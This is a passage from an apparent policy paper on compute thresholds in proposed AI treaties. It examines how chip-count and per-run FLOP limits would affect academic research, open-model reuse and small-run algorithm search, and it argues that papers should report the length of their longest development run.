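Hardware limits require another figure, the largest number of chips in use at once. The median paper studied by Hao and colleagues used four GPUs, well below the limit of 16 H100s (about 50 A100s in peak speed). But many academics run small jobs on large shared clusters. If the limit applied to the whole cluster, monitoring could cover a student using one GPU. The CVPR form can't show how common such jobs are because its field for the number of GPUs is ambiguous.

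The limits would also affect researchers indirectly, because many adapt open models that others have trained. One of the European Commission's examples is a much smaller model trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the level at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. Labs could keep using older models, but nobody could train a new one with that much compute.

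A treaty that limited only the size of individual runs would have the opposite weakness. He et al. did at least several hundred runs, and a company could search for better algorithms in the same way without any run reaching 10^22 FLOP. Barnett's results suggest that such small experiments can produce important innovations. Judging a limit therefore requires knowing both the size of the largest run and the number of runs, which few papers report.

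Even the sample compute statement given earlier doesn't show whether any development run was large enough for monitoring to apply. The final run took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would be monitored. The other 12 reported runs took at most 1,100 GPU-hours each, or about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and would be exempt. But the 21,000 GPU-hours of pilots, tuning and failures could be hundreds of small jobs or include one or two runs above 10^22 FLOP. Adding one line with the length of the longest development run would resolve this.
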